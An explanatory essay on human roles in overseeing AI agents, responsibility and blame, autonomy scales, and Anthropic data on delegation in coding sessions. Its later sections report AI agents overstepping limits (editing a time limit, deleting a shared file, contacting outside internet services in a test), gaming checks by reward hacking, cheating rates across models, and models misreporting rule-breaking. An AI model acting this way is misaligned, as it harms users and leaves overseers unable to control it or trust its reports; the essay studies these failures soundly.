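# Human roles in AI systems: from operator to architect and auditor, and who answers for the results

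## What operators, architects and auditors do, and what it means to answer for a machine

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is the work of directing an AI system, limiting what it can do and correcting it when it goes wrong. When computers carried out one command at a time, this work was hard to tell apart from using the machine. It has become a separate job with the spread of AI agents, which turn a goal into steps and carry them out with software tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a company's payment account. A person who gives an agent a goal no longer chooses each action. Most of the person's work comes before the agent starts or after it stops, with some watching in between. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) divides oversight along these lines into steering, real-time monitoring and auditing.

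An *operator* directs a system's actions one by one while it runs. An *architect* sets the system's objective, permissions and limits before it runs. An *approver* gives or withholds the consent the system needs before it takes certain actions. An *auditor* examines afterwards what the system did, or whether claims about it are true. Operators and approvers are "in the loop", meaning that the system's decision takes effect only once they act or consent; architects and auditors are not. The *developer* is the organisation that builds the system, and the *deployer* is the organisation that uses it in its own work or services.

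### One task done four ways

Take a bookkeeper at a small firm who has forty suppliers' invoices to pay by Friday.

A person who pays invoices by hand is an operator. She opens each invoice, finds its purchase order, compares the amounts and types the payment into the bank's website. Her software may add up the columns, but no money moves without her command. If a payment goes to the wrong account, it is because she typed the wrong number.

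With an agent that asks before every step, she becomes an approver. The agent opens the invoice, finds the order, fills in the payment and stops until she clicks yes or no. Instead of doing the matching herself, she judges whether it looks right from what the agent's summary shows her.

In the third version she writes her instructions once. The agent is to pay every invoice that matches a purchase order, pay nothing above £2,000, send no money to a bank account that a supplier has changed in the past month, and leave everything else in a folder for her. Then she connects the agent to the payment account and turns to something else. This is an architect's work, and the hard part is foreseeing what could go wrong. She included the rule about changed accounts only because she has heard of fraudsters who pose as suppliers and send firms new bank details.

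In the last version, the agent pays invoices as they arrive, and on the first of each month she compares the bank statement with the orders and the agent's log. She is an auditor, and when she finds a mistake, the money has already gone. Somebody still had to set the agent's objective and limits. That may have been her, or equally a manager who left two years ago, or the software company through its default settings.

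*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) compares user roles through a request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The model, the tools and the computer stay the same, and only the user's part changes. As an operator, the user plans the research, opens the browser and downloads the data, while the agent suggests search terms and bits of code. Two levels up, as a consultant, the user comments on a plan that the agent drew up, and can pause the agent but may be unable to take over its work. The full scale runs from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts all five levels and describes the approver as someone the agent turns to only for approval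 in specified risky situations.

Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, which developers can make separately from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. This also matters for blame, because a bookkeeper who clicks "yes" forty times in a row may never have chosen to be an approver. The developer may have given her that role, or the deployer may have assigned it in a settings menu.

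### Three ways to be "responsible"

Suppose one of the forty invoices is a fake and £1,800 goes to a fraudster. People at the firm will ask who is responsible, and they may mean who has to explain this, who deserves blame for it, or who has to pay.

Having to explain is *accountability*. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the political scientist Mark Bovens's 2007 paper on the institutions of the European Union, gives the standard definition. Accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify some conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. At the firm, the finance manager might have to explain the payment to the owner, who can ask why nobody telephoned the supplier and can discipline or dismiss the manager. Publishing the agent's log would not meet this definition, because nobody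 in particular would have to examine it and it need not lead to consequences for anyone.

The finance manager has a duty to explain what happened even if they were on holiday when the money left, but their absence matters a great deal to their *culpability*, which is deserving blame for a wrong. A colleague who had read the bank's fraud warning that week and still switched off the rule about changed accounts, to clear the backlog faster, would be culpable.

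*Liability* is a legal duty to pay for harm or bear a penalty, and it can fall on people who did their best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* describes the leading English case. A farmer learned that his hayrick might catch fire by itself. He tried to reduce the danger but made it worse, and the fire spread to his neighbour's cottages. The court accepted that he had acted to the best of his abilities but still held him liable, because the test in negligence is the care a reasonable person would have taken. Under strict liability, as Justia's *The Expansion of Tort Liability in the United States* explains, injurers owe their victims the full loss whether or not they were negligent or meant harm.

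So a person can be accountable without being culpable, like the manager on holiday, or liable without being culpable, as the farmer arguably was. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) argues that being to blame for a harm is almost always reason enough to make someone answer for it. Institutions may also hold people accountable who did not directly cause the harm, because of their rank, their wealth or their ability to explain what happened.

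### What blame requires

Philosophers usually hold that a person can be blamed for an action only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about it. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, traces these two conditions to Aristotle, who argued that an action must originate in the person and that the person must not be ignorant of what they are doing.

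The knowledge condition is the more complicated of the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks an arm. To be blameworthy, it seems, John must have been aware of what he was doing (he was not if he thought the button was a light switch), what made it wrong, what might follow, and, some philosophers add, what else he could have done. For the consequences, many writers require only that the harm was reasonably foreseeable, not that John actually foresaw it.

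Ignorance excuses John only if it is not his own fault. If the fitness centre gave him an operating booklet when it hired him and he threw it away unread, or if there was a warning sign above the button, most philosophers think he may be to blame after all. But on a strict view, he is to blame for his ignorance only if he was aware, when he threw the booklet away, that this was wrong and where it might lead, and people are seldom aware of that. Critics reply that this excuses far too many wrongdoers. A babysitter who forgets about a child's allergy and serves the wrong food, for example, seems blameworthy. The dispute matters to anyone who sets limits for an AI agent. An architect who once read about invoice fraud but did not think of it while writing the instructions has an excuse on the strict view and probably none on the critics' view.

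Each role meets the two conditions, control and knowledge, to a different degree. The bookkeeper working by hand has both. As an approver, she can stop any payment but knows only what the summary contains. As an architect, she controls the limits but doesn't know which invoices will arrive. As an auditor, she can know nearly everything about a payment but can no longer stop it.

### The operating manual

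For ordinary machines there is a settled way of deciding who answers. Andreas Matthias, then at the computing centre of the University of Kassel, described it in 2004 in order to argue that it was breaking down. As Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, sets it out, the operator answers for the consequences as long as the machine works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer answers if it does not. (Matthias's "operator" is whoever puts the machine to use, whether or not that person directs each action.)

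The operating manual divides responsibility between the manufacturer and the operator. It lists what the device will do in normal use and how it must be handled, so the operator can predict its behavior and decide how to use it. In that sense, the manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator, and responsibility goes with it. The operator accepts both by switching the machine on and using it as specified.

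The manual can be unwritten common knowledge. Candles come without written instructions, but nearly everyone in a society knows how to use one and what it may do. If a man burns his house down while using a candle properly, he is fully responsible, because everybody knows that candles can set fire to houses. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to explode and nobody can guard against behaviour that a device's instructions, written or unwritten, do not include.

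Sometimes no one is responsible under the rule. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole. Neither the technician nor anyone else had enough control to be at fault, so society covers the loss through taxes and insurance, as it does with other accidents.

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but the rule fits moral responsibility better because it bases blame on control. A court can order someone to pay on other grounds, as one did in the case of the farmer with the hayrick.

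### Many hands

The manual rule also assumes that "the manufacturer" is someone who can be at fault. Usually it is a large organisation, and large organisations have what the political theorist Dennis Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), called the problem of many hands. Thompson was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to decisions in so many ways that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. Each may have done something slightly wrong without doing enough to deserve blame for the whole.

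Adding up the small faults does not solve the problem. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, points out that after a disaster such as the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, which killed eleven workers and released nearly five million barrels of oil, investigators could blame everyone as much as is fair and still not account for all the harm. He finds the usual responses unconvincing. When a leader "takes responsibility", the leader typically suffers little and the search for those at fault stops early. When only the organisation takes the blame, its members are either all equally guilty or all excused, whatever each of them did. Thompson would rather describe the failure more narrowly, since it may be possible to say who skipped the usual safety precautions on a well even if nobody can be blamed for ruining an entire coast. For the future, he proposes naming particular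 people in advance to oversee how the organisation is set up, so that someone can be blamed if they neglect it, though he admits that this involves even more people.

Software has had this problem for decades. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum named the problem of many hands as one of four barriers to accountability in computing. A standard example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists software errors, poor testing, a badly designed interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports among the causes. One operator testified that she had grown used to the machine's cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety, and so missed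 the one that did.

Machine learning lengthens the chain of people who may have to answer for a result. Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues describe how one group chooses the data, another trains a model on it, a second company adapts the model to a purpose its makers may not have intended, and another group monitors it in use. A biased result could have started with any of them. They call tracing harm through borrowed models a technical challenge that people can address. Coeckelbergh adds that there are "many things" involved as well as many hands. A faulty sensor feeding a sound program can bring down an aircraft, and the investigation then has to cover whoever made and maintained the sensor too.

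### Why an agent strains the rule

The problem of many hands also applies to AI agents, which add a difficulty on the user's side. Passi and Singh argue that someone who uses an agent hands over discretion, the judgement about how to do the task, as well as the action they would hand over to an ordinary tool. Their example is the AI Scientist, a system for automating research that the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024. During testing, some experiments ran past the testers' time limit. The system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have tried to make the experiments run faster.

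Something similar could happen at the bookkeeper's firm. She tells the agent to pay every invoice that matches a purchase order. One invoice has no order, so the agent creates a matching one and pays. She used the product as its makers intended, and it didn't malfunction like a candle that explodes, since people buy an agent to find ways to reach a goal. No manual could have listed this step in advance, so it is hard to say that a manual gave her control over it.

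People have delegated the choice of method for as long as they have had employees, but a clerk who forged a purchase order could be questioned and blamed for it. Most philosophers think that present-day computer systems cannot bear moral responsibility, so any blame has to go to a person, if it can fairly go to anyone. Matthias calls the cases where no one can fairly be blamed the responsibility gap.

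## How decisions pass from the person to the system

When the bookkeeper's agent made up a purchase order, it took over a decision that used to be hers. Engineers have graded transfers like this since the 1970s, when some of the hardest cases were on the seabed. Divers could not safely go much deeper, and the remote-controlled vehicles that might replace them were clumsy. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people controlled these vehicles and their mechanical arms, and what changed when a computer did part of the job.

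One system under development in a laboratory at MIT could take a nut off a bolt. The operator guided the arm to the nut and stored a short program to grip it, turn it half a circle and pull. If the arm met more than a set resistance, the nut was still attached, so the arm went back, let go and started again. The operator no longer steered each turn, but did an architect's work by deciding beforehand how the system would test whether the nut was loose.

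### Ten levels

Sheridan and Verplank proposed a scale of ten levels, from the person deciding everything to the computer deciding everything. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) restated it in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, in the form most later writers cite. The paraphrase below applies the scale to one of the bookkeeper's invoices.

| Level | What the computer does | With an invoice |
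|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | She checks it and pays it herself |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | It lists pay now, pay later, query and reject |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It leaves pay now and query |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It recommends paying |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | It pays when she clicks yes |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It pays at noon unless she stops it |
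| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It pays and sends her a note |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | It pays and shows her the payment if she looks for it |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | It pays and mentions only payments it rates as unusual |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | It pays, whatever she does |

The biggest step is from level 5 to level 6. If the bookkeeper goes to lunch at level 5, the system waits for her, but at level 6 it sends the money at noon without her approval.

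She can't prevent a payment at any level from 7 to 9, but she knows less about the payments as the level rises. At level 9, the computer picks which ones she hears about. Blame depends on both control and knowledge, and the scale combines them into a single number that doesn't show how much of each she has left.

### Four functions

Parasuraman and colleagues divide automation into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. The researchers propose judging a design first by how well people perform with it, and then by how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

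The agent that asks before every payment is at level 5 on the ten-level scale. On the four-function scale, it rates near the top for gathering, because it opens the invoice and finds the order; for analysis, because it compares the two; and for acting, because it fills in the payment and sends it. It rates in the middle for deciding, because it proposes the payment and the bookkeeper consents.

Her consent counts for less when the system has already selected what she sees. A simpler program, also at level 5, could show her the original invoice beside the order, leave the comparison to her, and pay when she accepts the payment it proposes. She might then notice that the supplier's logo looks wrong, while the agent's summary may not include the logo.

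The agent with written limits is harder to place because a single number for the whole product would average two different jobs. It works at about level 7 for invoices under £2,000 that match an order, if it reports each payment. It works at level 1 for the invoices it leaves in a folder.

Human-factors researchers also doubt that such scales predict how people will behave. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that the existing models may not describe what operators of complex systems do. They want the field to study the problems that designers of real systems face instead of artificial test situations.

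### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues grade AI agents by what is left for the user to do. Even when the user is an *operator*, the agent can end up making decisions that should be the user's. Choosing which data source to trust, for example, takes judgement, so the agent has to recognise that choice and leave it to the user. Feng and colleagues list this as an open design problem.

A *collaborator* shares the work with the agent. In one example, a research project on generative AI, the user edits the agent's plan, gives it the reports to read and does the data analysis themselves. If the agent starts inventing references, the user can take over its task immediately. Handovers are difficult because a new user doesn't yet know what the agent does well, and the agent may be busy with a long task when the user wants it.

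When the person is a *consultant*, the agent revises its plan or redoes the work in response to their comments. The agent also chooses when to ask, and a question at the wrong stage gets a worse answer. A late correction can force changes throughout work the agent had finished.

An *approver* can specify in advance which actions need consent, and otherwise hears from the agent only when it gets stuck. In the example, the agent asks for a password at a login screen, but it chooses the datasets itself and skips any article it cannot access. The approver has no say in these choices, although they may affect the conclusions more than the password does. Feng and colleagues also worry that bored users will approve requests without thinking, and that an agent whose aims differ from the user's could exploit this to gain wider permissions. If the user has not listed the risky actions, the agent must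 decide which actions are consequential.

An *observer* can read the agent's activity logs and press an emergency off switch. Small errors can compound over many steps because nobody corrects them. Feng and colleagues see a case for such agents where users would add more mistakes than they removed, or in a sealed environment where the agent can't affect the outside world. They put the AI Scientist, the research system that tried to extend its own time limit, at this level.

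How much damage an agent can do depends on its tools as well as its level of autonomy. Feng and colleagues separate autonomy, how far an agent works without its user, from agency, which depends partly on the tools it has. An agent that can use only a calculator may run unattended for months and do little damage, while one with access to the firm's bank account can do a great deal with a single action its user has approved.

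### Who decides in a coding session

People have handed over the most decisions in software development, which also offers the best data. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In them, about 235,000 people used Claude Code, an agent that writes, edits and runs software using the company's Claude model.

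A model listed the meaningful decisions in each transcript and sorted them into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) and execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). It then attributed each decision to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

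This boundary differs from the one Parasuraman and colleagues draw between deciding and acting. Anthropic's study counts choosing a programming language as execution, but it is still a decision, and its effects on a firm may last for years. People in these sessions handed over much of the deciding as well as nearly all the typing.

A typical session had about four rounds, each made up of a user's prompt and Claude's work in response. Claude took about ten actions per prompt on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. The average was about eight when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about sixteen when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

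The model also rated, on a five-point scale, how expert each user seemed at the task. The rating depended on how precisely users gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and who corrected whom. An accountant who has never programmed in Python can rate as an expert if they know exactly which reconciliation rules the program must enforce and spot the case it gets wrong.

Expert sessions had about twelve actions per prompt, 140% more than the roughly five in novice sessions. Much of that gap comes from other differences between the sessions. When Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions, or about 40% more over the four steps from novice to expert.

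Success also rose with expertise. Anthropic counts a session as a verified success if the model classified the user as having achieved their goal and the transcript contains at least one piece of hard evidence, such as a passing test. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users at the intermediate level or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code written 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Training as a programmer mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs.

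These findings depend on a model's reading of the transcripts. Anthropic checked some of the labels against automatic records, which showed code changes in over 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or changing code. The records can't show whose idea a change was. Anthropic also compared its classifiers with a stronger model, which labelled most sessions the same way, but warns that the transcripts may be too long and complex for human readers to determine whether the labels are correct.

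The link between expertise and success may partly come from how the two are measured. A user who tells Claude to run the tests looks more expert for asking, and if the tests pass, that counts as evidence of success. Anthropic compared similar sessions to rule out some other explanations, but the comparison would not rule out this one.

The share of decisions also doesn't measure how much each one mattered, and one wrong command can wipe out a week of good planning. Anthropic could not see whether anyone later used the code. The study leaves out sessions that ran without a person taking part, which make up a substantial share of use. People presumably make the smallest share of decisions in those sessions, so 20% is probably too high an estimate of their share for coding agents as a whole.

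### Approving less and interrupting more

By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action, but users can switch to full automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience did this in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of the agent's turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic takes this to mean that people change how they supervise. A beginner who approves every step has little reason to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something looks wrong.

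That is plausible, but the data allow for other readings. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and that some people may be adjusting a default they dislike. The approval figures also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out in February 2026 had to average about five a day. Some of these heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start. Even at the higher rate, they left about nine turns in ten alone, and they may have been watching those turns closely or hardly at all. Neither figure measures how well people judged the approval prompts they received.

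Claude also pauses on its own to ask for clarification, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. It paused most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of pauses), while 11% of pauses were requests for approval or confirmation. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). The system therefore plays a large part in determining when people make decisions. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, but says that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

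Outside Claude Code, the study looked at individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. One likely reason for the drop is that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Anthropic, which sells agents, uses such findings to argue against rules requiring a person to approve every action. It prefers to focus on whether people can monitor the agent and intervene.

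### Code and research at Anthropic

The transfer has gone further inside Anthropic. The company reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September. It is hard to tell how fast that share has grown, because two June reports on the same Anthropic essay gave different figures. The Next Web's report was titled *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, while The Decoder put the share at over 90%.

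Writing code is mostly execution, but research involves more choices about what to do next, and the shift to AI is more recent there. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind that estimate. An earlier internal experiment tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web reports that Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

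The work has not sped up in proportion. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), on the company's August risk report, says that Anthropic found AI had made its research significantly faster but did not yet believe the speed had doubled. Its staff still have plenty to do, though less of it is writing code.

### What the scales leave out

The ten levels and the five roles both describe one user and one system. Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues (2026), in *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*, start instead from a team. In their view, an agent's level depends on the task, the context and how the team is organised.

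Hasan and colleagues apply this idea to a tool that helps decide what a new piece of software should do. The tool has one human user and several AI agents with job titles. While the team drafts requirements, the developer and quality agents only make suggestions to another agent. When the team ranks the requirements, these two agents produce rankings that feed directly into the result, so the agents move up a level. Hasan and colleagues have applied the idea only on paper, to this one tool, and have not yet tested whether it helps anyone run a project.

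At the top level, an agent may also change who takes part and which constraints apply. Such an agent could route a payment around the person who was supposed to approve it. The agent's rating would then be out of date, because the agent had replaced the arrangement it described.

An AI agent can also be the approver. Osmani, in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, describes a feature of the coding agent Codex that sends some final approvals to a separate reviewer agent. Feng and colleagues define a "user" as a human or an AI, so an agent that answers to another agent can sit at the same level on their scale as one that answers to the bookkeeper. The difference matters to anyone who wants to know which person consented.

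People in the loop may not know their role. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure what the agent could do and what they themselves were supposed to do. Some misunderstood when they had to take over. Others hesitated to type anything because they could not tell how far the agent would go with it. People who don't know they are supposed to take over have little of the control that the word "collaborator" implies, even if a designer calls them that.

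The scales also don't show who chose the level. In Claude Code, Anthropic sets the default, the user can change it, and Claude adds pauses of its own. Anthropic describes autonomy as something the model, the user and the product construct together. In a workplace, the employer also influences the level. Suppose two firms both run their payment agent at level 5. At the first, the bookkeeper asked for the approval prompts because she didn't trust the agent, and she spends an afternoon reviewing them. At the second, the manager gives the bookkeeper ten minutes to review forty prompts. If a fake invoice gets through, the first bookkeeper bears considerable responsibility and the second bears very little, though workers in the second position have been held responsible for decisions they did not really make.

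Feng and colleagues propose certificates for AI agents. A developer would submit an agent to an outside body, with evidence that it operates at no more than a given level of autonomy. The body would test the agent and certify it for a particular set of tools and a particular setting, and the developer would have to renew the certificate if either changed. The certificate would record the developer's part in setting the agent's autonomy, but not the part played by the manager who allowed ten minutes for forty prompts.

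## Setting objectives and limits before the system runs

The bookkeeper with ten minutes for forty approval prompts would have had an easier job if someone had set up the agent so that only three payments needed her approval. The architect does this setup by stating the goal, defining what counts as done, ranking conflicting aims, granting permissions, marking irreversible actions, and deciding when the agent must stop or ask.

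In a hypothetical online shop, the customer service manager assigns an AI agent to answer complaints and instructs it to "resolve complaints quickly". A technician connects the agent to the order records and the payment account. A customer then writes that a £90 jacket she bought ten weeks ago doesn't suit her. The shop accepts returns for thirty days, so a member of staff would have apologised and refused a refund. The agent refunds the £90 within four minutes, she thanks it, and the complaint closes.

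### From goal to plan to execution

Passi and Singh use the term *goal-plan-execution gap* for the difference between what someone asks an agent to do and what it does. A language model makes the plan and other software carries it out, so errors can enter at either stage. The shop's agent carried out its plan correctly, paying the right customer the right amount. The error was in the plan, which called for a refund because that was the quickest way to satisfy a customer who wanted her money back.

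An agent with a clear goal and an obvious plan can also make mistakes in carrying it out. Passi and Singh saw this in a computational biology laboratory, where biologists and computer scientists test how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary lab work. The team sets a task, runs the agent, and then examines the output and logs.

One task used recordings of fruit flies while a small light went on and off. The agent had to compare the flies' speed with the light on and off by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the group. Its answers fell within the team's margin of error, so it passed. The team found only by reviewing the agent's steps that it had used one fly's data in place of all the others', and that this fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed.

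Ryo, the project's lead researcher, described an even smaller mistake. In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground or swinging, and match those labels to a second file showing when the fly was walking. The programming language Python counts from zero, while MATLAB counts from one. If the agent moves data between them without allowing for this, every label shifts by one video frame, but the code still runs without errors and the graph looks plausible.

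These few cases come from one laboratory, so they can't show how often agents fail like this. To prevent such failures, an architect would have to know the tools the agent uses. Someone who has never used MATLAB, for example, is unlikely to write an instruction saying that its array indices start at 1.

### The goal, the finish line and the order of priorities

The laboratory team argued over how much of the method to put in the agent's instructions. A minimal prompt gave the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and functions for reading the data. Rachel, the project supervisor, worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the task, so that passing would be weak evidence of the agent's competence. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal prompt cost more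 to run.

For a shop, the difficulty in specifying a task is the work of writing everything down, not the risk of making the task too easy. Passi and Singh point out that this work can cancel the benefit of delegating. But the manager could have conveyed much of what was needed by adding a copy of the returns policy and one sentence, such as "Give customers what the returns policy allows, and explain the decision to them".

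The manager also has to define what counts as done, unless the software already does. If the help-desk program marks a complaint as resolved when the customer stops writing, an agent that refunds everyone will score very well. The laboratory's check had a similar weakness because it covered only the final numbers. If the team had also required separate averages for each fly, the duplicates would probably have revealed what the agent had done.

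Most jobs have several aims, and people tend to leave the obvious ones out of their instructions. Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, gave an example in a 2026 interview with The Register. As The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* recounts, an agent told to upgrade a database can fixate on deleting and recreating it. Anyone who wants the upgrade also wants the service to keep running, and cares more about that than about finishing today, but may not think to write it down.

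Brandwine said that telling the agent it lacks permission to delete the database doesn't help, because it looks for another way to reach the same goal. Amazon had more success explaining that deletion would disrupt a live service and telling the agent not to cause such disruption. Brandwine called the results "dramatically better" but gave no figures. The explanation may work because it supplies the missing priority, which also rules out other harmful ways to reach the goal. The shop's manager could do the same by writing that the agent must follow the returns policy even when this takes longer or leaves a customer unhappy.

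### Permissions, irreversible actions and stopping

Instructions are text that a model interprets, and it may misread them or fail to follow them. Other software can enforce permissions even when that happens. Passi and Singh similarly distinguish guidance from configuration. Guidance includes giving the agent context, revising its plan with it and breaking a large task into small ones. Configuration sets boundaries, such as which folders and outside services the agent can reach, how much computing time it may use and which actions need approval. The shop's manager supplied only guidance, while the technician configured the agent and let it refund any amount on any order.

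Amazon combines several kinds of limit on its agents. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, and each agent has a maximum set of privileges. Within that maximum, the system generates a narrower policy for each task, based on what the user is trying to do. An agent upgrading one database should therefore be unable to touch the others. But the system has to infer the user's intention to write the policy, so if it misunderstands, the limits could be wrong as well as the plan. Amazon's employees also want broad access for their agents, while its security staff want narrow permissions.

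Some actions need tighter limits because nobody can reverse them. The shop can cancel store credit issued by mistake, but it will struggle to recover money it has paid to a customer. An action can also harm people the agent has not considered. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an example from the tests behind Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models behave on safety tests. An agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several software teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

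Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* contains 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. An AI classifier labelled 43% of them as overeagerness, 17% as destructive actions, and 6% as reward hacking, which is cheating to pass a check. It rated 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. The reports are unverified and come from people who chose to post about a problem, so they are weak evidence of how often agents cause damage. Still, they suggest that an architect should worry about an agent doing too much as well as about it cheating.

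An agent also needs a rule for when to stop. Britain's AI Security Institute once gave a model a cybersecurity task that a configuration mistake had made impossible. According to 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report on the institute's tests, the model kept looking for a solution and eventually wrote and ran code that contacted internet services outside the institute's systems, which set off a security alarm. The attempt did no damage, but a limit on time or failed attempts might have ended it sooner.

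At the shop, the agent could hand a complaint to a person when the order is outside the returns period, when the customer mentions an injury, or when the day's refunds pass £500. The manager has to limit these triggers, because people who receive too many requests stop reading them properly.

### Which omission let the refund through

The jacket refund would not have happened if someone had told the agent that the returns policy mattered more than speed, or had set the payment account to reject refunds on old orders.

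Correcting either one would probably have prevented this refund, but the shop needs both. If the agent has the policy and unlimited access to the account, its next misreading will still cost the shop money. If it has a refund limit but no policy, the only information it gets is that the payment failed. It might then send the customer a £90 voucher instead, much as Brandwine's agent looked for another way to replace the database.

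| What was missing | Who could have supplied it |
|---|---|
| The returns policy, ranked above speed | The manager, who wrote the instruction and knew the policy |
| A block on refunds for orders over thirty days old | The technician, if the product has such a setting; otherwise its developer |
| A measure of success other than closed complaints | The manager, or the developer of the help-desk program |
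| A rule for handing unusual requests to staff | The manager, if the shop gives someone time to deal with them |

The employee who looks after the complaints queue could not have supplied any of these, although she will probably have to explain the refund to the shop's owner.

### Meeting the objective by a shortcut

Better instructions would have helped the shop because its agent broke no rule it had been given. Agents also engage in reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. For example, an agent told to make a program pass its tests might alter the tests and leave the program broken.

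In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Its researchers ran each model through 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, and repeated each variant five times. They counted it as cheating when an agent tampered with the scoring, reached a goal in a way that defeated its purpose, or crossed a boundary it should have respected. Each rate below is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

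| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences between models' cheating rates may be due to chance. Faisal reports that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it may cheat about as often as GPT-6.2 Sol or Gemini 4 Neon. But the difference between under 1% and over 60% is far too large to be chance. Choosing the model may therefore prevent more cheating than any wording of the instructions, and in many products the developer makes that choice for the customer.

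Even at the lowest rate, 0.8%, an agent that handled a thousand complaints a week for a shop would cheat on about eight of them. Nobody knows whether that rate applies to complaints, which may offer more or fewer opportunities to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios.

Explicit rules do not reliably prevent cheating. In July 2026, AISI reported on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic working on cybersecurity tasks with a defined scope and rules. AISI counted a model as cheating if it went outside the scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. According to 茄子, the rate of attempted cheating ranged from 7.8% of runs (Claude Mythos Preview) to 14.1% (GPT-5.4, in 67 of 475 runs). Some models searched the internet for existing solutions, and others attacked systems that were not part of the task. The true rates may be higher, because AISI used an AI monitor that can miss cases. The models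 did not always admit to breaking the rules when researchers asked them.

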